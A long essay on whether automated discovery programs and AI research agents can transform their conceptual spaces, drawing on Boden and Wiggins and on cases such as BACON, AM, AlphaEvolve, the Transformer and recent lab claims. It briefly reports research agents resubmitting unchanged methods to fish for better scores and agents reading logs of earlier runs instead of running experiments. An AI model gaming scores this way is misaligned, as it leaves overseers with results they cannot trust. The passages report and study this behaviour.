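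The agents' first hypotheses were sensible, and the original authors recognized them as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents responded poorly when the first tests failed. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent used small tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

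The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other language models, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This is weak evidence that language models are better at judging research than at doing it because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites work showing that reviews by language models concentrate too much on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

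Originality was the highest or joint highest mark for both papers, so a lack of new ideas was not the only reason for rejection. The experts noted new datasets and some new methods, built mainly on earlier work. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. The Personas agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect, which its reviewers thought potentially interesting. This may be a new fact, but it is stated in terms the field already used.

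Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is near. The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures, so a fault in one model or its tools is a less likely explanation. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

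### Methods for ten alignment failures

Agents do much better when someone gives them a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train other language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

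The human researchers chose the failures and three to five benchmarks for each. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 60 per cent before training and 80 per cent after, the share is 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three benchmarks, which discourages methods that work on only one. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0, while one with 0.3 on all three gets 0.3.

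Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing its next method, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate program scored the result and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on larger models.

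For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the scores.

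The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the best one would look about 5 points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded these methods. They say they regard the contest as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

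Most of the methods adapted known techniques. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on work from 2023. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For jailbreaks, the methods combined two existing techniques, extra safety training and directly editing the model's internal activity associated with refusing. In a sycophancy test that was run only once, removing the literature survey lowered the result from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the possible improvement.

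The human ideas may not have been any more original. A language model gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and gave the human ideas 36 and 41. When the agents could submit only methods that the model rated sufficiently novel, their scores rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. Requiring novelty can push agents away from their usual techniques, but a language model's score is weak evidence that specialists would find the result new.

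In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to propose a method for these problems, though they still relied on people to identify the problems. For example, people had recognized sycophancy as a distinct fault and built tests for it before the agents started. Chen and colleagues note that the agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

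### How much research do the laboratories' agents do?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their use of agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the index rates tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

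By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People also set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

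These figures are evidence of a rapid change in how the companies work, although outsiders can't yet check them. They measure how much of the work agents do and how independently they do it, not whether the ideas are new. The 26 per cent would include an agent that repeated a standard experiment from a one-line prompt, but not one that suggested a new concept under close direction.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up very little of the text its agents produce. This fits its statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence about the value of the agents' plans, because a good research idea may take one sentence to state even if testing it takes thousands of lines of code.

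### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Anthropic's best-known claim of a discovery by its agents comes from biology. On 23 September 2026 it announced that Claude had found an unusual system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a repeating pattern of DNA somewhat like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

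Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the repeats. The task was more open than Adam's because nobody had told the agents what form a finding should take. But the scientists chose the type of enzyme and did the laboratory experiments.

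A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says his team had not yet published its findings but had shared important ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

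According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for noticing the repeats and recognizing that they and the enzyme might belong to one system. Mestre says his team had done this more than a year earlier.

If Mestre is right about the dates, the finding was not H-creative, however Claude reached it. If Anthropic is also right about the training data, the finding was still P-creative, like Simon's model of word frequencies, though here no literature search would have found the earlier work. Specialists need to see the dated records of Mestre's team to settle whether the finding was H-creative. To settle whether it was P-creative, someone independent would have to inspect Claude's training data and the agents' full instructions, which The Irish Times says Anthropic's scientists did not disclose.

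The biological importance of ART is also uncertain. Nobody has yet shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and the work has not been peer-reviewed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's announcement. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary. For now, "ART" names a combination of features that biologists can already describe, and it will become a more useful concept if experiments show that those features work together.

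## What the cases share, and whether any program transformed its space

Here are short answers to the four questions for each case. "Old terms enough?" means "Can the addition be written in the program's starting vocabulary?"

| Case | What people supplied | What the program added | Old terms enough? | Who or what judged it | New to specialists, and adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Variables, data, forms of law | Laws, properties such as specific heat | Yes, given the law | Fit within a tolerance | Almost all rediscoveries |
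| AM | 115 concepts, about 250 heuristics, Lisp | Numbers, primes, conjectures | Yes | Its own ratings, then Lenat | No |
| Eurisko | Heuristics, slots, simulators | Heuristics, slots, designs | Yes | Simulations and Lenat | Perhaps one chip device, used by Lenat's group |
| Meta-DENDRAL | Spectra, theory of the instrument | Rules for how molecules break | Yes | Fit to spectra, then chemists | New, little used |
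| Graffiti | Graphs, invariants | Inequalities | Yes | Tests on graphs, Fajtlowicz, then proofs | Many new, about 80 papers |
| HR | Tables of facts, production rules | Number concepts | Yes | Colton, then a sequence encyclopedia | A few, 17 sequences accepted |
| Adam | Model of metabolism, form of hypothesis | 12 gene functions | Yes | Growth tests, then biologists | New but modest |
| A-Lab | Predicted compounds, ingredients | 41 claimed materials | Yes | Its X-ray software, then outside chemists | Disputed, probably not new |
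| SciNet, AI-Newton | Simulated data, tasks or templates | Variables, laws | Yes, sometimes as a huge formula | Accuracy on the data | No |
| AutoML-Zero, Lion, DiscoRL | Operations, tasks | Learning rules | Yes, sometimes as a huge formula | Scores on test tasks | Some new, Google uses Lion |
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | Problem, first program, scorer | Constructions, algorithms | Yes | The scorer | New, people extended some |
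| Language-model proofs | Stated problems, training data | Proofs, counterexamples | Apparently | Lean or mathematicians | Many new, people built on at least one |
| Research agents | Literature, tools, often a score | Methods, papers | Apparently | Benchmarks, reviewers | Some new methods, little sign of adoption yet |

People supplied the primitives in every case and nearly always decided what would count as success. DiscoRL is a partial exception because its designers left some of the agents' predictions undefined. Anthropic's enzyme search is another, because the scientists asked only for interesting examples.

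Over fifty years, the programs' results became more novel but not clearly deeper. AM and HR had the most freedom to form concepts, and most of their concepts were trivial or already known. Specialists made more use of programs that answered questions they were already asking. This may be partly because specialists already know why they want an answer to their own question, whereas a new concept has to prove useful first.

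Mistakes about novelty are also common. Other people had already found AM's maximally divisible numbers, HR's refactorable numbers, six of Adam's gene functions, the activation function Swish, the ten Erdős solutions credited to GPT-5 and probably the A-Lab's materials. In the cases of HR, Adam, the A-Lab and GPT-5, someone had relied on an incomplete database or website.

### Boden's verdicts on the early programs

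In 1994 Boden classed BACON, GLAUBER, STAHL and DALTON as exploratory because they could not fundamentally alter their own conceptual spaces. She added that people had told the programs what was relevant. BACON, for instance, rediscovered Archimedes' principle only after its designers told it that one can immerse objects in a known volume of liquid and measure the resulting volume. In 2009 Boden went further, arguing that the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematical patterns describe nature at all.

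The evidence supports Boden. BACON's list of terms grows during a run, but the forms of law it can try stay the same. She credits the BACON programs with a few historically new results, including a more general version of Black's law, but a program can find a new law without changing the space it searches.

Her claim that Meta-DENDRAL enlarged its space by adding rules is harder to defend, because the program only explored its space, whether that space consists of molecules or rules. If it consists of possible molecules, it was already complete. Buchanan notes in *An AI Model of Creativity* that DENDRAL's generator could in principle produce every possible structure, so new rules only helped it choose among them. If the space consists of rules about where molecules break, Meta-DENDRAL found new ones, but it built them from operations its designers had supplied.

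Boden lists AM among the programs that can transform their spaces to some extent, and calls it slightly H-creative because of its work on maximally divisible numbers. She also reports critics' objections, such as that AM got help from Lisp and that AM's criteria of interest were fixed, and concludes that the extent of its creativity is unclear. The claim of H-creativity fails because Ramanujan had already examined these numbers, although Buchanan says that Stanford mathematicians had to search the literature to learn this.

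The strongest case for a transformation by AM is its step from lists to numbers, which let it reach ideas it could not have reached otherwise. But the step relied on an operation that Lenat had supplied, so it is unclear whether AM transformed its space.

Boden credits Eurisko with transforming its own processing style because it had heuristics for changing heuristics. This is literally true, since Eurisko edited its rules and kept some of the results, but it could not change the test that determined which fleets were good. Boden also mentions a patent on one of Eurisko's designs, but that would show only that the design was new.

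### Wiggins's three sets of rules

The verdict on Eurisko needs a distinction between changing what a space contains and changing how one searches it. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, supplies one. He starts with a universe U of all possible concepts, including unfinished ones, and adds three sets of rules:

- R picks out the members of U that belong to the conceptual space C.
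- T determines how a particular person or program moves from one concept to the next.
- E determines which concepts are valuable.

A whole field usually shares R, while T is an individual's technique. An expert organist and a beginner may agree on what counts as a Bach chorale, but only the expert can harmonize one at sight.

A small example based on Kekulé's problem shows how the rules work together. Suppose that chemists want to know how four carbon atoms join up in a molecule. If we ignore the hydrogen atoms and the difference between single and double bonds, there are six ways to connect the four atoms in one piece, and these six make up U. The chemists' R has two rules:

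- Rule A: no carbon atom joins more than two others.
- Rule B: there are no closed loops.

Experiments suggest that all four atoms have equivalent positions, so E accepts only arrangements with this property.

| Rules in force | Arrangements allowed | Any with four equivalent atoms? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Chain | No |
| B only | Chain, star | No |
| A only | Chain, ring | Yes, the ring |
| Neither | All six | Yes, the ring and the one in which every two atoms join |

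The chain fails because its end atoms differ from its middle ones, and the star fails because its central atom differs from the others. The chemists can't find the ring until they drop rule B.

Choosing which rule to drop is also a search. Its initial state is the pair of rules, its operator drops one, and its evaluator checks whether any arrangement now passes the test. BACON's search through columns of numbers has the same parts. Wiggins therefore describes transformation as exploration at a meta-level, where one searches rule sets instead of molecules.

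Dropping a rule may not be enough. If the chemists build molecules only by attaching a new atom to the end of a chain, they will never make a ring, even without rule B, so they must change T too. Wiggins calls a change in R *R-transformational* and a change in T *T-transformational*, and says that only a change in R is a paradigm shift.

Boden replies that exploration and transformation still differ, because only transformation changes any of the space's rules, even if the higher-level rules that make the change stay fixed. Both arguments are sound. Wiggins shows that transformation doesn't require a different kind of process, and Boden points out that it changes what people can find afterwards.

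But neither argument shows that transformation is a greater achievement than exploration. As Wiggins points out, changing a rule may add only one unimportant concept to a space, while exploration may find a valuable concept that is extremely hard to reach. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) counts a change as transformational creativity only if it is valuable.

It also notes that one can stack many such levels. In the example, adding an operator that replaces rules as well as one that drops them would be a change at the next level up. Eurisko could edit its heuristics and even its control loop, but not the Lisp system that ran them. Anyone who says a program transformed its space therefore has to say which level they mean.

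Search at the meta-level is older than any program in the table. Buchanan cites Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program, which learned how to evaluate a position and also searched for a good set of features to base the evaluation on. He proposes a similar general method, in which a program first looks for a solution within its given framework. If it finds none, it removes an assumption, introduces a new feature or lets a quantity become negative, and tries again.

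### Classifying the later programs

Graffiti, HR, Adam and the A-Lab explored, since people had fixed the operations that each could use and the form its results would take.

FunSearch is harder to classify, because the function it rewrites determines the order in which another program adds points to a cap set, and so is part of that program's T. FunSearch therefore transformed how the other program searched, just as Eurisko transformed its own search. The definition of a cap set (R) and the preference for large ones (E) stayed the same. Lion is similar, because an optimizer determines how training moves through a network's possible weights. But at the level of the searches the designers set up, both cases are exploration.

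The classification is most open to dispute for programs that form their own variables. SciNet received angles as seen from Earth and ended up storing combinations of angles as seen from the Sun. This could count as transforming the vocabulary of its data or as exploring the functions its network could compute. The case for transformation is stronger for DiscoRL, because its learning rule determines what some of the agents' predictions represent, so an agent's representation changes in a way that nobody specified. But each such rule is one of many possible settings of a network's weights, so the system as a whole can still be described as exploring those settings.

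Among the mathematical results, the unit-distance proof seems combinational. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture led mathematicians to change their approach, though they made that change themselves. Research agents can choose their own methods and sometimes their own questions, so their programs don't prevent them from changing R or even E. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never tried a fundamentally different approach when their first ideas failed.

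None of the programs replaced its standard of success with one that specialists came to prefer. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as a central gap. It argues that finding the best candidate in a fixed space does not show that a system can recognize and revise an inadequate space or evaluator. It concedes that some existing systems may already do part of this.

Boden considers evolutionary programs the best candidates for transforming their space. Critics reply that such a program can only get better at using the kinds of input its programmer foresaw. Boden answers with a University of Sussex experiment in which researchers evolved electronic circuits in real hardware. They wanted oscillators, but one circuit turned out to be a primitive radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor and that worked partly because someone had left a soldering iron plugged in.

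The researchers' description of the space did not include radio reception, so the circuit is a better example of leaving a space than anything in the table. But the evolutionary process had no concept of a radio, and people had to work out afterwards what the circuit was doing. Wiggins would call this serendipity, because he thinks true transformation requires some awareness of the rules one is changing.

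### Expressible or reachable?

These disagreements often depend on how one describes the space. For example, *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) uses "exploratory" for an agent that searches a universal space until it finds a new conceptual space, a process Boden might well call transformation.

The problem is worst for programs that write general-purpose code, such as AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch. As Wiggins notes, if a conceptual space already contains the whole universe, there is nothing left to transform. If AlphaEvolve's space contains every possible program, then AlphaEvolve can never transform it, however original its output. But by the same argument, Einstein did not transform physics, because German and mathematics could already express his theory. In *Generative Creativity*, Thornton (2009) asks students in what sense a new concept was impossible if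 the agent was able to construct it.

A better test is whether the discovery program could have reached the idea with its old rules in the time it had. AutoML-Zero's language could express its two-layer network from the start, but the space to search was enormous. The evolved program has 12 instructions, and the full system offers 65 operations for each. That gives 65¹², or about 6 × 10²¹, ways to choose the operations alone. Trying them all at 10,000 programs a second would take about 18 billion years. Real and colleagues made the search feasible by removing unnecessary operations and letting evolution build on partial successes.

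Reachability is a matter of degree. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) likewise treats the difference between exploration and transformation as quantitative, because a hard constraint may block a search from some regions, or the search may merely be biased against them. A faster computer could therefore reach by exploration what once required transformation. Showing that a program transformed its space requires stating the computing budget and comparing what the program finds with and without the change of rules. Lenat did something like this when he removed equality from AM, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Eurisko with its heuristics frozen.

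The test also helps with language models. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that they are capable of at most combinational or exploratory creativity, because they rely on the distribution of their training data. But a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so in principle it can write any text. The argument works only if text expressing a transformation is too improbable to turn up in practice, which has to be tested by experiment. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers tended to produce similar hypotheses, even on open-ended tasks. This suggests that models produce a much narrower range of ideas in practice than they can express.

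People also start with existing ideas and habits. Boden explains Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring by three things he already had: an association between snakes and molecules, the distinction between open and closed curves, and the habit of considering the opposite of an assumption. If we still credit Kekulé with a new concept, we can't rule out a program just because it was given heuristics. How much work remained between the starting point and the result matters more.

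How a program stores its rules also matters. Boden describes a program that drew acrobats but could never draw one with a single arm. Its drawing procedures assumed two arms, and it did not store "number of arms: 2" as an item it could change. Eurisko's small slots avoided this problem by letting the program reach new heuristics, though Lisp could already express them.

### Can agents replace a theory they were taught?

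Recent formal work has made the definitions more precise without settling which programs qualify. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, which Wiggins co-wrote, defines a transformation as happening whenever the next item of experience changes a learner's hypothesis, and proves that the item need not be new. For example, a learner that records its confidence alongside its hypothesis changes what it has written after every item, even one it has seen before. The definition is consistent but too broad for judging discovery programs, because it would count any program that updates an estimate as transformative. Schapiro and colleagues propose combining a language model with a map of a field's assumptions, so that the system can look for assumptions to change, but they report no test of this.

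Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tested agents directly in an artificial world with 36 objects. They taught the agents that each object is a separate individual that works at its own rate, which was exactly true of the first examples. Later, some objects fell silent at odd moments, because several of them were one hidden individual that could act in only one place at a time. In each part of the world, a local explanation, such as a clash between channels, was also plausible. But to explain everything at once, an agent had to give up the assumption that each object is an individual and introduce hidden individuals.

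Eleven language models tried this in a simple agent program, with 200 actions per attempt. When they had to find the new description themselves, they rejected the old assumption in 46 per cent of attempts on average, but none introduced the hidden individuals or redefined the variables. Their language could express the idea, since they could easily have written "these three objects are one individual" in their notes. A prepared script could gather the evidence needed for the final prediction in 39 actions, so the limit on actions doesn't explain the failure.

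Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, used their developers' own agent software, and one of them did redefine the variables without help. This is some evidence that an agent can change a representation it was taught. However, each system played only four versions of the world, and the stronger systems differed from the weaker ones in both model and software.

The agents had difficulties beyond inventing the description. When Li and colleagues gave them a document that explained the hidden individuals, they ran about three times as many experiments but made only about one more of the 18 possible findings. No system predicted the final test exactly within 200 actions. One did within 600, but only after receiving both the document and a convenient summary of the evidence. The scoring relied on what the agents wrote down, so an agent that used an idea without stating it got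 no credit for the change.

*EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap on 26 research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. The agents' models predicted the data more accurately than human scientists' models but supported far fewer of the insights that experts were looking for. Because the benchmark specifies 306 insights in advance, it may miss a useful idea that the experts did not expect.

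## What the record implies for automated AI research

AI companies hope that agents will soon do most of the work of improving AI. It is less clear whether those agents could replace today's methods or only tune them. The history of discovery programs suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Past discovery programs worked with representations and evaluators that people supplied.
2. Agents that do AI research will work this way too.
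3. A program that works this way can refine the methods it starts from but can't replace them.
4. Automated AI research will therefore refine present methods, and people will have to find the replacements.

The cases support the claim about past programs, with partial exceptions such as the predictions in DiscoRL that had no predefined meaning. The claims about agents and about what a program can do with supplied tools are easier to dispute.

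### How much thirteen cases can show

None of the thirteen cases in the previous section's comparison table produced a new framework that specialists adopted. If each case had the same chance p of producing one, the probability of no successes in thirteen would be (1 − p)¹³. That probability falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 0.21, so the count alone can't rule out a success rate of one in five.

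The cases in the table are not a random sample, because they were chosen partly for their fame. But a program that had founded a new framework would be more famous than any of them, so the forgotten programs probably did not found one either. This strengthens the record as evidence about older kinds of programs, but the record is weaker evidence about systems with far more knowledge and computing power.

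Human researchers seldom produce frameworks either. Suppose, for illustration, that one research paper in 10,000 introduces a new framework. A program as original as the average human author would then have to write about 7,000 papers to have an even chance of introducing one. Most of the programs in the table produced far less than that, so their failure to introduce a framework doesn't show that they were worse at it than people.

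### What language models change

Adam could express only one kind of hypothesis. A language-model agent writes general-purpose code and ordinary English, so it can express almost any machine-learning method, along with reasons to doubt the current one. But it may still be unable to find a good idea that it could express.

A language model's edits are also more likely to be useful. Lenat and Brown attributed AM's success to small edits that were often meaningful, and language models' edits to machine-learning code seem to be often meaningful too. Most of ASI-Arch's designs, for example, passed its first, undemanding tests. But the edits most likely to run are probably those that resemble code people have already written.

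Language models are also trained on text from many fields, which helps them combine ideas. He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026) test this in *GIANTS* by giving a model the earlier papers that a later paper built on and asking it to predict the later paper's main insight. They collected 17,000 examples and trained a small model on the task. A separate model that predicts citations rated the trained model's insights above those of the original version in 68 per cent of comparisons. However, the benchmark supplies the right earlier papers, and finding them is a large part of the work because there are about 170 billion ways to choose three papers from 10,000.

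Finally, an agent can write a new benchmark as easily as a new method, whereas Eurisko could not change its own test of success. But the agent might choose a test that is too easy to pass. The British research agency ARIA (2026) found that agents with access to logs from earlier runs sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the answer from new experiments. Someone outside the system therefore still has to check the agents' measures. Human researchers also have to satisfy reviewers and funders, though, and this has not stopped them from replacing old methods.

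### The Transformer: a new design from old parts

The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, is a good test of whether supplied tools allow only refinement. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a network for translation. Most of its parts already existed:

| Part | What it does | Available by |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | One half reads a sentence and the other writes the translation | 2014 |
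| Attention | Gives more weight to the relevant input words | 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | 2015 |
| Position information | Tells the network where each item comes in a sequence | 2015 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one sentence to each other | 2016 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the values inside a layer on a similar scale | 2016 |

The paper added parallel attention calculations and a scaling factor. Attention scores a pair of words by multiplying two lists of 64 numbers term by term and adding the products. If the numbers are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores typically vary by about √64 = 8. A word that scores 8 points higher than another gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight, so one word gets nearly all the weight and the network learns slowly. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces this ratio to about 2.7.

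The Transformer's boldest change was to remove recurrence. Leading translation networks had been recurrent, which means that they processed a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer relies on attention instead to carry information between words. Even this change had precedents, since some translation networks already used convolutions instead of recurrence, and a 2016 network for comparing sentences relied mainly on attention.

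In Boden's terms, the Transformer was mostly combinational, though it also dropped a rule that many designers followed, so one could call it a modest transformation. It did not change the field's standard of success. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on an established English–German test, where it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The previous best system had scored 26.4.

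This is a counterexample to the premise that supplied tools allow only refinement. The researchers used mostly familiar parts and a test that other people had chosen, yet their design replaced the leading method. A pessimist can still argue that agents won't create new frameworks, but this conclusion is weaker, because AI can change a great deal without them.

Could a program have found the Transformer? Zoph and Le's 2016 search for a recurrent cell could not, because every candidate was recurrent. Suppose someone had instead listed ten optional parts, including recurrence and self-attention, and let a program switch each one on or off. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs. The smaller Transformer in the 2017 paper took 12 hours to train on eight graphics processors, so training every design would take

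1,024 × 12 × 8 = 98,304 processor-hours,

or about five days on 800 such processors, the number Zoph and Le used. A real search would also have to try different sizes and learning rates. Still, computing power was probably a smaller obstacle than thinking of the right list, with recurrence as an optional part.

A search that makes one change at a time could also miss changes that need to be made together. Without recurrence or position information, the encoder can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so removing recurrence first makes the network worse. Adding position information first barely helps, because a recurrent network already reads the words in order. A program that kept only clear improvements could therefore reject both changes. A language model has an advantage because it can work out that the changes belong together and propose them at once.

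The evaluator would also have had to reward fast training. A recurrent network takes 50 successive steps to read a 50-word sentence, while self-attention can compare all 2,500 pairs of words at the same time. A test that trained every network on the same number of examples, regardless of how long training took, would have missed much of this advantage.

Automated search later improved the Transformer. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started its search from the human design and matched the quality of the large Transformer with 37.6 per cent fewer parameters. This fits the pessimistic pattern well, since people supplied the new design and a program refined it.

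### When a better idea scores worse

The Transformer's published results were excellent, but Steven Levy's history of the project in *Wired* (2024) reports that early versions were no better than LSTM networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that Transformers trained on about 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below conventional networks of similar size, but did better than them when trained on 300 million. An agent that tested ideas only on the smaller dataset would have rejected the design.

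Kirgis and colleagues' TabPFN agent made the same kind of decision when it rejected approaches after small tests. A system could keep low-scoring ideas for longer, as AlphaEvolve does by evolving several groups of programs separately. But most low-scoring ideas are bad, so keeping them wastes a lot of effort, and the system needs a basis for choosing which ones to keep.

Sometimes an existing theory fits the data so well that a program has almost no error to reduce. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that this was the case before general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to be caused by an undiscovered planet. Replacing the theory would have done little to reduce a program's prediction error. The replacement also looked worse than Newton's theory at first, since Einstein's 1913 draft had ten complicated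 equations and still could not explain Mercury's orbit.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump from experience to new axioms. He thinks they would need a simulated physical world in which to run thought experiments. The history supports his point about prediction error, but his conclusion is too strong. He accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, much as it notices a bug in code. An evaluator could reward a program for resolving such conflicts even when the measurements match existing predictions. Einstein said that words played little part in his thinking, but his way of reaching relativity may not be the only one.

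### Tests with a cutoff date

It is hard to test whether a model could make such a jump, because current models have read about the famous ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It gave a small open-weight OpenAI model pairs of explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair consisted of Einstein's explanation and Hendrik Lorentz's. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Lorentz had kept the ether, the supposed medium of light, by proposing that objects moving through it shorten.

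| Pair | Correct with real names | Correct with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still identified relativity in disguise because its formula is so distinctive, but it got only 17 of the other 48 disguised trials right, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The test used five pairs, repeated 12 times each, and a larger model might do better, but the result shows why success on a famous example proves little.

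A cutoff date avoids this problem. In *The Einstein AI Model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it could not know about. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes an "Einstein test" that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026. Developers would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an exception among humans, so the test would measure superintelligence.

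Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Zahavy regards this as the crucial jump, and a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. To pass, the model would still have to connect gravity with curved space-time and find the right equations, but testing whether it could make that jump would require a cutoff before 1907.

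Nobody has reported a model that passes, though researchers have begun to build suitable ones. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text from before 1931. They suggest asking such models to produce later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of computing machines, but report no discovery so far. Given examples of Python, a modern programming language, models of this kind wrote a few correct one-line programs. For one of these, a model turned an encoding function into its decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, an edit as small as AM's.

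talkie also shows how hard it is to enforce a cutoff. The model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany because some later text got past the filter. Its developers also used a current Claude model to judge its answers during training, which may have passed on modern habits. And poor scans make old text hard to learn from. Ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

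*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable the description of each event is under the model and tests whether the model can recall the event. Failure to recall later events is evidence against leaks only if the model can recall earlier ones. The same caution applies to a discovery test, because a model could fail simply because it is too weak to understand the physics of 1911.

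Researchers can test stronger models by using more recent training cutoffs. *InquiTree* (2026) turned 30 papers into research tasks and found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. The paper cites this as evidence against accepting current models as autonomous scientists. But the newer papers may be harder, and a model that does worse on them may still be able to make discoveries.

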